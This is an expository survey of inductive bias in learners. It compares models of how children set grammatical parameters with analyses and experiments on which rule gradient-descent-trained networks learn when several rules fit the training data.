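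In some languages the position of stress depends only on counting syllables. In others it also depends on what the syllables contain, and a heavy syllable, such as one that ends in a consonant, attracts stress. The learner assumes by default that the contents don't matter. The cue for the other setting is a pair of words with the same number of syllables but different stress, such as "agenda" and "cinema" in English. A learner that tried to work out the rest of the stress system before settling this point would find the two words contradictory. Once it has settled this point, it can compare words whose heavy and light syllables fall in the same places.

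This learner has no local maxima of the kind Gibson and Wexler found, because it doesn't judge a setting by whether the whole grammar can parse a sentence. However, it needs its cues, defaults and order in advance, and they amount to a good deal of innate knowledge. They are also hard to specify. Pearl (2021), in *Modeling syntactic acquisition*, considers how a child learns whether question words move to the front of the sentence, as in English, or stay in place, as in Mandarin. The obvious cue for movement is a question word that appears away from the position where the listener interprets it, as in "What did the penguin do?" To use it, the child has to know which words are question words and understand enough of the sentence to notice that one is out of place. The child also has to disregard echo questions such as "The penguin did what?", which English speakers use to express surprise.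 The cue for the Mandarin setting is less clear. If there isn't one, that setting has to be the default, or the child has to treat the absence of movement as evidence.

English stress is a hard test because so many words are exceptions. *Necessary Bias in Natural Language Learning* (Pearl, 2007) compared cues with a method based on parsing, and searched for orders of setting the grammatical parameters that lead to the English values. From this and two other case studies, Pearl concluded that learners can succeed on ambiguous data with many exceptions if they learn only from a subset that reflects the underlying system more cleanly.

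### Waiting for unambiguous sentences

The structural triggers learner, which Janet Dean Fodor proposed in 1998 and developed with William Sakas, also learns only from clear evidence, but it doesn't need a separate list of cues. It finds the evidence with the parser the child already uses to understand sentences. Each setting of a grammatical parameter is a small piece of sentence structure, or treelet, such as a verb with its object to the right. When the child's current grammar can't parse a sentence, the parser can borrow treelets that the grammar doesn't yet contain. If only one set of treelets works, the child adopts it permanently. If several sets work, the sentence is ambiguous and the child learns nothing from it. Fodor and Sakas have also described less strict variants.

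In Gibson and Wexler's space, "John ate an ice-cream" fits five of the eight grammars, so the structural triggers learner ignores it. "Quickly John ate an ice-cream" fits only English, so the learner uses it to fix all three settings at once. The learner that was stuck at the local maximum heard the same sentence repeatedly but could not use it. Five of the 12 English patterns fit no other grammar, so if all the patterns are equally common, the structural triggers learner waits 2.4 sentences on average for one of them.

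The wait can be much longer when there are more grammatical parameters. Sakas calculates it from the number of grammatical parameters that a typical sentence involves, e, and the probability that the sentence is ambiguous about any given one of them, a. If the ambiguities are independent, the first sentence that is clear about everything takes an average of

1 ÷ (1 − a)ᵉ

sentences to arrive. With e = 10 and a = 0.6, that is 1 ÷ 0.4¹⁰, or about 9,537 sentences. Learning all 30 settings takes 9,878 sentences on average, so the learner spends nearly all of its time waiting for the first useful one. Progress is quick after that, because a sentence only has to be clear about the settings that are still open.

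Sakas also considers sentences that vary in complexity. The table compares the average number of sentences the learner needs to set 30 grammatical parameters in the two cases.

| Chance that a sentence is ambiguous about a given grammatical parameter | Every sentence involves ten | Sentences involve up to ten, in equal proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 40 |
| 40% | 221 | 86 |
| 60% | 9,878 | 209 |
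| 80% | 9,772,740 | 648 |

At 80% ambiguity, the learner in the middle column needs more than twice the 4.28 million sentences that Johnson cites as a child's total. The learner in the right-hand column needs only 648 sentences, because simple sentences involve few grammatical parameters and are more likely to be unambiguous about all of them. Whether the procedure is realistic therefore depends on how ambiguity is distributed in the speech children hear, which Sakas regards as an open empirical question.

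Gould (2015) raises a different objection in *Syntactic Learning from Ambiguous Evidence*. A child who changes a setting only on clear evidence should never adopt a wrong one, yet children make systematic errors that look like wrong settings, and adults who grew up with the same language sometimes end up with different grammars. There may also be no unambiguous sentences for some settings. Gould instead proposes a probabilistic learner that looks for the grammar most likely to have produced everything it has heard, including ambiguous sentences. This learner can make temporary errors and use indirect negative evidence. In simulations, it reproduced errors that Swiss German children make with the position of verbs in embedded clauses, as well as variation among Korean speakers.

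### Grammars in competition

Charles Yang introduced the variational learner in 2002. It gives each grammar a probability and adjusts the probabilities gradually, instead of holding one grammar at a time. *Three Equations* (Yang, 2018) describes the simplest version, which uses a rule that psychologists developed in the 1950s to model learning from reward.

For each sentence it hears, a learner with two grammars picks A with probability p or B with probability 1 − p, and tries to parse the sentence with that grammar. It then raises the grammar's probability if the parse succeeds and lowers it if the parse fails. The learning rate γ, a small number, controls the size of the change.

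| Grammar picked | Result | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parses the sentence | p + γ(1 − p) |
| A | Fails | p − γp |
| B | Parses the sentence | p − γp |
| B | Fails | p + γ(1 − p) |

With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the probability of A rises to 0.55 if A parses the sentence and falls to 0.45 if A fails.

The long-run result depends on how often each grammar fails. Say that A would fail on a share c_A of the input and B on a share c_B. The probability of A goes up when the learner picks A and it succeeds, or picks B and it fails. The chance of one or the other is

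U = p(1 − c_A) + (1 − p)c_B.

The increase is then γ(1 − p), and otherwise the probability falls by γp. The average change per sentence is therefore

γ(1 − p)U − γp(1 − U) = γ(U − p) = γ[c_B(1 − p) − c_A p].

The average change is zero when c_B(1 − p) = c_A p, which gives

p = c_B / (c_A + c_B).

Below this value p tends to rise, and above it p tends to fall. If A never fails and B sometimes does, then c_A = 0 and the limit is 1, so the learner commits to A. If A fails on 10% of the input and B on 30%, the limit is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the learner keeps using A about three quarters of the time and B the rest, however many more sentences it hears. Its probability for A keeps fluctuating around 0.75, and the fluctuations are smaller if the learning rate is low. Mixed input therefore leads to a stable mixture of grammars rather than a single one, even though A fits the input better.

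The limit doesn't depend on how many sentences fit both grammars. Such a sentence rewards whichever grammar the learner picks. It raises p by γ(1 − p) with probability p and lowers it by γp with probability 1 − p. These changes cancel out on average, so ambiguous sentences only slow the learner down.

The same formula gives the speed of learning. Each sentence reduces the average distance from the limit by a fraction γ(c_A + c_B). With γ = 0.01 and the failure rates of 10% and 30%, the distance halves about every 173 sentences. If A never fails and B fails on only 1% of sentences, the distance takes 40 times as long to halve, or about 6,900 sentences. A child should therefore be slow to learn settings for which clear evidence is rare.

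In her 2021 chapter, Pearl discusses a child for whom 30% of the data fit only a grammar with moved question words and 5% fit only a grammar without them. She concludes that the child would converge on movement. Under the rule above, however, the probability of movement would level off at 30/35, or about 0.86. For it to reach 1, the child would need to recognize the 5% as something else, such as echo questions, and ignore them.

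If A is the right grammar and B generates everything A does and more, neither grammar ever fails, so the average change is zero for every value of p. The learner will still drift towards one of them at random. This is the subset problem again, and the basic variational learner has no protection against it.

A learner with many grammatical parameters keeps one weight for each parameter, because keeping a probability for each of a billion grammars would be impossible. ("Weight" here is a term from linguistics, unrelated to the weights in neural networks.) For each sentence, the learner builds a grammar by choosing every parameter's setting according to its weight. If the grammar parses the sentence, the learner rewards all of its settings, including any wrong ones that made no difference to that sentence. The limit for two grammars doesn't carry over directly here, but Yang cites a mathematical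 proof that the learner reaches the target grammar in the limit, and simulations in which it did so reliably and efficiently with 13 word-order parameters.

### Missing subjects in children's English

Young children learning English often leave out subjects, as in "Want cookies". According to Yang, they do so up to 30% of the time, although adults rarely speak to them like that. An early explanation was that they had set a grammatical parameter to the Italian or Chinese value and later switched it to the English one. But their sentences as a whole don't resemble those of children learning such languages at any age, and the omissions fade gradually, whereas a switch should make them drop suddenly. Others argued that the children already have the English grammar and drop words only because long sentences are hard to produce.

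On Yang's account, the children use a mixture of an English-like grammar and a Chinese-like one. Chinese speakers can leave out a subject that is clear from the context. If they have moved another phrase to the front of the sentence as its topic, they can still leave out the subject when that phrase is something like a time or place, but not when it is an object. A child who sometimes uses such a grammar should therefore say things like "Where go?" but not "Who see?" meaning "Who did they see?"

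The recorded speech of a boy called Adam fits this prediction. He left the subject out of 120 questions that began with a question word, and 114 of these used a word like "when", "where", "why" or "how". Of his 215 questions about a grammatical object, only six lacked a subject. If he had dropped subjects just to save effort, he would have had no obvious reason to keep them in questions about objects. Adam is only one child, but he reproduced a detail of Chinese grammar that nothing in his English input could have taught him.

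The slow decline also fits, because the clearest evidence against the Chinese-like grammar is rare. It comes from sentences with a subject that refers to nothing, such as "There is a car coming", which make up about 1% of the speech that English-learning children hear. This is the slow case in the calculation above. Children learning languages that allow null subjects use them in an adult-like way much earlier.

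### A simulation of the null-subject stage

Robyn Orfitelli and Nina Hyams proposed in 2012 that commands contribute to these omissions. The command "Play with blocks" is a normal English sentence without a subject. If a child mistakes it for a statement about what somebody does, it looks like evidence that English allows null subjects.

To test how children interpret such sentences, they had 30 children in Los Angeles, aged two and a half to almost four, listen to a story and then judge a puppet's comments. Children under three took the sentences without subjects as commands only 40% of the time. Those aged three to three and a half did so 64% of the time, and the oldest group about 90%. The youngest children therefore had difficulty understanding sentences as well as producing them.

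Dey and Sakas (2025), in *Performance and competence intertwined*, simulated what this confusion would do to a variational learner. They used an artificial language resembling English, one of a collection of 3,072 languages defined by 13 grammatical parameters. The 100 simulated children each heard about ten million sentences, the estimated number that a child from a professional family hears by age five. Commands made up 16% of the sentences before age two and 18% afterwards. The simulated children misread many commands as statements at first and fewer as they got older, at rates fitted to Orfitelli and Hyams's results.

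Dey and Sakas had to modify the learner because a grammar with optional subjects can parse every sentence that a grammar with obligatory subjects can. They first tried a version that credits the obligatory-subject setting whenever it can parse the sentence. All 100 simulated children learning a language with optional subjects reached the wrong setting. The final version has two learning rates. It moves slowly towards obligatory subjects when a sentence fits both settings, and quickly towards optional subjects when a sentence fits only that setting.

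In the simulation of English, the weight on optional subjects began at 0.5, rose quickly to about 0.8, and then declined until the learners settled on obligatory subjects. The weight rose again briefly at age two, when the share of commands went up. The pattern was similar whether the learners' ability to recognize commands improved in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. Dey and Sakas conclude that misread commands probably contribute to the null-subject stage.

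The simulation shows that the explanation can work, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The rates of misunderstanding came from the children's behaviour, and Dey and Sakas chose the learning rates by trial and error. The fast rate was 40 times the slow one, and the result depends heavily on this ratio. Let w be the weight on optional subjects, m the share of sentences that are misread commands, and R and r the fast and slow rates. If the other settings are already correct, the average change in w per sentence is

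w[mR(1 − w) − (1 − m)r].

With m = 0.16 and R = 40r, the weight levels off at about 0.87, close to the peak in the simulation. With R = 8r, the ratio that Dey and Sakas used in an earlier test of the same learner, the weight levels off at about 0.34. It would then fall from the start, and the learner would never use the null-subject grammar most of the time. An independent estimate of the two rates would make the simulation a stronger test.

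### Do grammatical parameters exist?

All these learners choose from a list of settings that linguists supply, and linguists disagree about whether such a list exists. In 2004 Frederick Newmeyer argued that the whole approach had failed. One of his objections, which others share, is that the number of proposed grammatical parameters keeps growing. German puts verbs after their objects in subordinate clauses but most prepositions before their nouns, so a single head-direction setting can't describe it. A linguist can add a separate grammatical parameter for prepositions, then add more for the next language that doesn't fit. Linguists still haven't agreed on a list, although estimates of around 30 parameters are common.

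A related complaint is that properties expected to occur together often don't. Early accounts held that a single setting produced null subjects and several other features of Italian, including the freedom to put the subject after the verb, as in "È arrivato Gianni" ("Gianni has arrived"). Critics point to languages that have some of these features without the others.

This matters for learning because the clusters were supposed to let a child learn several constructions from evidence for one. If null subjects and postponed subjects come from one setting, a child who has heard plenty of null subjects doesn't need to hear postponed ones. If every construction has its own grammatical parameter, the child needs evidence for each one, and the settings become little more than a list of facts to learn.

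To accommodate the exceptions, many linguists who still work with grammatical parameters now attach them to individual words or classes of words, such as auxiliaries, instead of to the language as a whole. This gives up much of the original promise that a few settings would determine the rest of the grammar.

Yang replies that a theory of learning doesn't have to wait for the right theory of grammar. The variational learner works with any finite set of hypotheses, including ones a child has constructed from experience, and Yang and his colleagues have used it to model how children learn the meanings of words. He also argues that the label matters less than the observation that English-speaking children use a grammatical option that speakers of other languages use but nobody around them does. Adam's questions suggest that something restricts the grammars a child tries out, but they don't establish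 whether that restriction is specific to language or comes from more general features of human thought. Yang regards this as unresolved.

The objections are most damaging to the cue-based learner, which needs a cue, a default and a place in the order for every grammatical parameter. Learners that keep a weight for each choice can handle a longer list, since 300 independent choices require only 300 weights. But they would still need to hear sentences that bear on each choice, and the list would no longer explain how children generalize to constructions they have rarely or never heard.

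## How does gradient descent choose among rules that fit equally well?

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights rather than choosing from a list of rules. If two rules fit the training data equally well, the loss favours neither, so the rule the network learns depends on its initial weights, how the weights determine its outputs, and how the training algorithm updates them. Researchers call the resulting preference implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss.

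### Two features that always agree

A very small model shows how this works. It has to predict a number z from two features. In every training example, the weak feature x₁ equals z and the strong feature x₂ equals 2z. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + 2w₂)z.

The model fits perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. It could use only the weak feature (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), only the strong one (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.5), or any of infinitely many mixtures.

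Suppose both weights start at zero and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)z² for w₁ and twice that for w₂, because the strong feature is twice as large. Every step therefore moves w₂ twice as far as w₁, so w₂ = 2w₁ throughout training. Substituting this into w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives 5w₁ = 1, so training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The trained model blends the two features, with the strong one contributing 0.8z, or 80% of the output, and the weak one contributing 0.2z.

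Now make each weight the square of a trained number, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and start both trained numbers at 0.01. The data are the same, and the model can still use either feature or mix them. But the slope for u₁ is now the old slope for w₁ multiplied by 2u₁, and likewise for u₂. Each trained number therefore grows in proportion to its current size, like money earning compound interest, and u₂ has twice the growth rate of u₁. If the steps are very small, then by the time w₁ has grown by a factor of m, w₂ has grown by a factor of m²:

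w₁ = 0.0001m and w₂ = 0.0001m².

Training stops when 0.0001m + 0.0002m² = 1, which gives m ≈ 70.5. The weights are then about 0.007 and 0.496, so the strong feature produces 99.3% of the output.

Both models are perfect on the training data. The table shows what they do when the features come apart.

| Test input | Weak feature alone | Strong feature alone | Linear model | Squared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
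| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.99 |
| x₁ = 5, x₂ = −2 | 5 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.96 |

If only the sign of the output matters, both models follow the strong feature in the first row. In the second row, the weak feature is large enough to change the linear model's answer but not the squared model's. A few tests like the first row could therefore make a model that uses both features appear to use only the strong one.

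### The effect of the starting point

Of all the pairs of weights that fit, the linear model finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. That pair is the blend, with a sum of 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the strong feature alone. The squared model comes close to minimizing the sum of absolute values, which is lower for the strong feature alone (0.5) than for the blend (0.6). Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to produce sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero.

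Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived a formula that connects the two cases. They gave each feature two trained numbers and set its weight to u² − v². All the trained numbers start at the same value α, so every weight starts at zero and can become positive or negative. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimizes

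Q = α² × the sum over all weights of q(w/α²),

where q(s) = 2 − √(4 + s²) + s·arcsinh(s/2).

When α is large, w/α² is small and q behaves like a square, so the model blends. When α is tiny, q grows only slightly faster than the absolute value, so the solution is sparse. Woodworth and colleagues call these the kernel and rich regimes. For the two features above, the formula gives these results:

| Starting value α | Share of the output from the strong feature |
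|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% |

The commitment is weaker when the features are closer in strength. If the strong feature were only 10% larger than the weak one, starting the trained numbers at 0.01 would give the strong feature a share of about 71%. To reach 99%, they would have to start at about 0.00000000002. Woodworth and colleagues make the same point more generally, and suggest that running experiments in the truly rich regime may be computationally infeasible.

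*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) reports that reaching the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values requires starting values that are both small and uniform. In the squared model, if u₁ starts at 0.1 and u₂ at 0.01, the features end up with equal shares, because the weak feature's larger starting value exactly offsets its slower growth.

Adding layers to a network strengthens the preference for sparse solutions. In a two-layer network, each weight is the square of a trained number. With three layers, each weight is a cube, and starting at 0.01 reduces the weak feature's share from 0.7% to less than 0.001%. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) also found that the bias towards sparsity was stronger in deeper networks of this kind and weaker when the initial weights were large.

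These networks are unusual because each feature has its own path to the output. In a fully connected network, every feature feeds into every unit of the next layer. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that a two-layer fully connected linear network minimizes the sum of squares even from a tiny starting point. On the two-feature problem, it would learn the 80% blend. A small starting point therefore doesn't produce commitment unless the architecture also favours commitment.

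Infinitely small steps are another idealization. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to steps of ordinary size and any number of layers. Earlier results for deep networks needed impractically small steps. The paper covers both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In both cases, the network behaves as if it had started from slightly different values, and the difference shrinks in proportion to the step size. The theory still covers only linear networks with separate paths.

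### Learning features one at a time

If the features carried different information, the squared model would learn the strong one first and the weak one later. In the example, it never learns the weak feature because fitting the strong one has already removed the error. A training program that made both features grow at the same rate would end with a different mixture.

Gradient descent moves furthest in the directions that reduce the loss most. Muon, a recent training method that developers have used for models such as DeepSeek-V4, instead rescales each update so that all of its main directions have the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on images that each contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel. In training, the pixel's position also identified the digit, so a network could use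 either feature. On test images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, networks trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape, while networks trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

SGD doesn't always avoid shortcuts. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, and Muon did better than SGD because it also learned some of the digit's shape.

In one experiment, networks were trained to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats. The correct mapping was the same for every pair, but the training data included only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD learned a shared mapping that worked on the other 35. A simplified version of Muon reached the same training loss on the same data but failed on most of the other pairs, so the difference came from the path each method took during training.

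### Counting weight settings

Some researchers think the path gradient descent takes matters less than the number of weight settings that implement each rule. They imagine choosing weights at random until a setting fits the training data. If many more settings implement one rule than another, this random search will usually find the rule with more settings, and gradient descent may do so too.

The two-feature model can illustrate this if it only has to predict whether z is positive. It predicts yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, so it fits the training data whenever w₁ + 2w₂ is positive. On the test input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2, its prediction follows the strong feature if 2w₂ is larger than w₁. If every direction in the plane of weights (w₁, w₂) is equally likely, the settings that fit span 180°, and those that also follow the strong feature span 126.9° of that, or about 70%. A randomly chosen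 setting that fits would therefore follow the strong feature about 70% of the time, while gradient descent from zero always finds one that does.

In larger networks the shares are far more uneven. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define P(f) as the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Given training data S, the probability of getting f by random choice is

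P(f | S) = P(f) ÷ (the total P of all functions that fit S),

provided that f fits S. To compare this with gradient descent, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, usually stopping each one when it classified all its training examples correctly. They then counted how often the networks gave each pattern of answers on a test set.

The two probabilities were closely correlated for several kinds of network, on data including handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and film reviews. P(f | S) varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, and the most probable functions were simple and made few errors on the test set. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias. They also found smaller differences that depended on the training method and its settings.

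Those smaller differences may matter for which rule a network learns. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and two candidate rules can agree almost everywhere on such data. Dragutinović and colleagues found a clear difference between training methods when they tested on images where the features disagreed. Mingard and colleagues also estimated the random-choice probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

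Experiments that sample weights directly have given conflicting results. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) review two in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* One found that random choice generalized about as well as gradient descent, and the other found that it did worse, especially in wide networks. Alexander and colleagues then studied a problem simple enough for proofs, reconstructing a table of numbers with a simple underlying structure from an incomplete set of measurements. Random choice becomes no better than ignoring the data as the network gets wider, but approaches perfect generalization as it gets deeper. Gradient descent did well in both cases. At least for wide networks on this problem, the share of weight settings that produce each rule can't explain why gradient descent generalizes.

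Researchers also define "simple" in several ways that aren't equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes. The definitions include how rapidly the output changes as the input changes, how briefly one can describe the function, and which functions a network learns first. Phuong (2021), in *Underspecification in deep learning*, found that in one type of problem, networks tend to learn rules with a large margin, meaning a wide gap between the classes. But *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks learned a feature that let a straight line separate the classes, even when a more complicated feature had a larger margin. Anyone predicting that networks will choose the simplest rule therefore needs to define simplicity in advance.

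### Free energy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, has a precise measure of this kind. It starts from the observation that one can often change a network's weights without changing its output. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, compares the loss to a landscape of valleys with level rivers along the bottom. The more directions a river extends in, the fewer weights are effectively in use.

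The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. Near a solution, some share of weight settings have a loss within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this share falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If all d weights matter independently, λ is d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller. The linear two-feature model has two weights, but only the sum w₁ + 2w₂ affects the loss, so λ is ½ rather than 1.

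The theory applies to a Bayesian learner, which doesn't choose a single setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability and updates these probabilities as it sees data. The probability of a region of weight settings depends on its free energy, which for n examples is approximately

F = nL + λ log n.

Here L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. Regions with lower free energy are more probable.

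Suppose a simple rule has λ = 10 and a complex rule has λ = 14, but the complex rule's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. Over n examples, the complex rule's complexity penalty is higher by 4 log n and its total loss is lower by 0.001n.

| Examples | Cost of complexity | Gain from better fit | More probable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 1 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 36.8 | 10 | Simple |
| 43,000 | 42.7 | 43 | About equal |
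| 100,000 | 46.1 | 100 | Complex |

The change is sharp. At 10,000 examples, the difference of 26.8 makes the simple rule over 400 billion times as probable, if we ignore the smaller terms the formula omits.

Sparse feedback could produce a loss difference of 0.001 if one example in a thousand distinguished the rules and the simple rule's loss on it was higher by 1. If no examples distinguished them, the complex rule would never gain from a better fit, but its extra complexity penalty would keep growing, so more data would make the learner more confident in the simple rule. Ambiguous examples therefore push this learner towards the rule with the smaller λ, whereas they leave the variational learner's probabilities unchanged on average.

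*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It treats learning as finding the shortest message from which someone could recover the training labels. The message has to describe the rule and then correct its errors, so its expected length is a fixed number of bits for the rule plus some bits for each example. A more complex rule takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the message only if there are enough examples for the shorter corrections to outweigh the longer description.

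Marty and colleagues tested this theory on images of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the correct answer. The images also carried small watermarks, which predicted the answer well but took many examples to learn. The theory predicts that as the amount of training data grows, a network will rely first on colour, then on the shape of the digit, and finally on the watermarks. They report that the networks changed features in line with the theory, so more data can move a network away from the intended rule as well as towards it.

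It is less clear whether the free-energy formula applies to gradient descent. A Bayesian learner's probabilities don't depend on where training started, but a network follows one path from one starting point. SGD with a constant step size sometimes behaves approximately like Bayesian sampling, because its random batches add noise to the weight updates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) relies on this connection but treats two questions separately. It uses λ to determine which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and experiments to find out when SGD moves from one solution to another.

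The squared two-feature model shows that the two preferences can differ. Every perfect fit in that model has λ = ½, whether it uses the weak feature, the strong feature or a mixture. The λ log n term is therefore the same for all of them, but gradient descent starting from 0.01 puts 99.3% of the output on the strong feature.

### Delayed generalization

Sometimes a network changes rules long after it has fitted its training data. In the standard demonstration, a network learns to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It trains on only some of the possible sums and soon gets all of these right, but does badly on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the others rises abruptly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

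According to a common explanation, the network develops two competing circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out a computation. One forms quickly and memorizes the answers, while the other forms slowly and computes the sum by a general method. Once both can produce correct answers, the training loss barely distinguishes them, and weight decay determines which one prevails.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It favours whichever circuit can produce the same output with smaller weights. A memorizing circuit has to store something for each example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, whereas a general circuit doesn't. If the dataset is small enough, the memorizing circuit may need smaller weights than the general one, and the general circuit may never replace it.

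The linear two-feature model can show why the change is delayed. If it starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, it fits perfectly using only the weak feature. Without weight decay, the slope of the loss is zero there and the weights never move. If each step also shrinks the weights by 0.01%, and the data correct any loss of fit much faster than that, the weights move slowly along the line of solutions towards 0.2 and 0.4, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. On the test input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2, the output falls gradually from 1 towards −0.6, changing sign after about 9,800 steps. Someone who recorded only the sign of the output would see a sudden change of rule, long after the training loss had stopped improving.

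The rule that weight decay favours depends on how the network uses its weights. In the squared model, weight decay penalises u₁² + u₂², which equals w₁ + w₂, so it pushes towards the strong feature alone instead of a blend. In a study of networks that classified strings of parentheses, the effect of weight decay varied with depth.

Some evidence supports the idea of competing circuits. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work that analyzed a small network trained on clock arithmetic, found a circuit that used waves to compute the sum, and developed ways to track the circuit as it formed. But they also cite grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that isn't a neural network. Competition between circuits is therefore unlikely to explain every case.

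Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a general one with a lower λ. They derived formulas for λ in small networks that square the total input to each hidden unit, and compared the formulas with experiments. Estimates of λ from the training data alone tracked when the networks began to generalize. This doesn't show that the lower λ causes the change, since weight decay or another part of the training process could cause both.

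### Training on the overlap of two groups

Clock arithmetic has one natural general rule. Researchers trained networks on operations from group theory to find out what happens when there are two. A group is a set of elements with a way of combining any two into a third. For example, the 24 ways to rearrange four objects form a group called S₄, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Half of these rearrangements are "even", meaning they take an even number of swaps. Pairing each of the 12 even rearrangements with an independent two-way switch gives another group with 24 elements, A₄ × Z₂.

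The researchers matched up the elements of the two groups so that the operations agreed on at least half of all pairs. They trained networks only on the pairs where the operations agreed, so the training data fitted both groups perfectly and every remaining pair was a distinguishing input. Each training step used all the examples, so only the initial weights differed between runs.

Of 10,000 networks, 93% learned neither group, 6.5% learned S₄ and 0.5% learned A₄ × Z₂. In another experiment, 100 networks were trained on the overlap of two groups of 120 elements. About 4% learned one group and 6% the other, but the sample is too small to establish a preference. In a third pair, one group was commutative (the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter), and it was the only group any network learned. This fits the idea that networks tend to learn simpler rules, but the researchers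 could not find a measure of a group's complexity that predicted in general which group networks would learn.

They also measured the final training loss, the size of the weights and the estimated λ of each of the 10,000 networks. Networks that learned S₄ tended to score lower on all three measures than networks that learned A₄ × Z₂, which usually scored lower than networks that learned neither. The training loss and λ were highly correlated, which surprised the researchers. The experiment therefore can't separate a preference for low λ from a preference for circuits that reduce the loss more efficiently. Many networks that learned neither group also had a low λ and a low loss. They may have found some other simple rule that the researchers didn't recognize.

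To find when a network's choice became fixed, the researchers made small random changes to its weights at different points in training and then continued training. The choice became stable some time after the start, but well before the network's answers revealed it on inputs where the rules differ. The researchers also taught networks the whole of a 120-element group, then continued training them only on its overlap with another group. About 7% partly lost the group they had learned while still getting every training example right, so a network can drift away from a rule even when its feedback never contradicts that rule.

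The starting weights had so much influence here partly because more than one rule fit the data equally well. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how much networks vary between random seeds. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or tracking a position, and usually tested them on trials twice as long as in training. Networks trained on harder versions of a task varied less in how well they performed on the longer trials, even though their weights differed more. Larger networks also varied less. Huang and colleagues suggest that a harder task leaves fewer workable solutions. But less variation between seeds doesn't mean the networks have learned the intended rule, since a strong inductive bias can lead all of them to the same wrong rule.

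## Which rule do networks learn in experiments where two rules fit?

Researchers can measure a network's inductive bias by training it from scratch on data that fit two rules, then testing it on inputs for which the rules give different answers. Most of these experiments use English grammar or simple video games. The results depend on the architecture, the length of training, the data and the random seed, and later experiments overturned several early conclusions.

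### Recurrent networks and English questions

McCoy and colleagues used this method to test how architecture affects whether a network learns the linear or the hierarchical rule. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal summary after each one. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The networks were also trained to copy some statements unchanged, including ones like "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". This exposed them to the kind of sentence that distinguishes the rules, but they were never trained to turn one into a question.

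The researchers looked only at the first word of each question because most networks made small mistakes elsewhere in the sentence. For the statement about the newts, "do" indicates the hierarchical rule and "don't" indicates the linear one. The table shows the median share of hierarchical answers among 100 networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Type of network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
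|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Failed in-distribution | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs have extra components that control what the summary retains. Attention lets a network use its summaries of earlier words while it produces the question. None of these features has an obvious connection to grammar, yet they changed which rule the networks tended to learn, and the two kinds of attention had opposite effects in simple networks and GRUs.

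GRUs and LSTMs behaved differently partly because a GRU keeps every number in its summary between −1 and 1, while some of the numbers in an LSTM can grow without limit. The lack of a limit may make it easier for an LSTM to count words, and so to follow a rule about word order. Adding a limit to the LSTM with attention by position raised its hierarchical score from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

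A second task tested whether any of these networks favored hierarchical rules in general. The networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb agrees with its subject under the hierarchical rule, which gives "swims", and with the most recent noun under the linear rule, which gives "swim". All the networks in the table that could do the task on sentences like those in their training data followed the linear rule, including those that had favored the hierarchical rule for questions.

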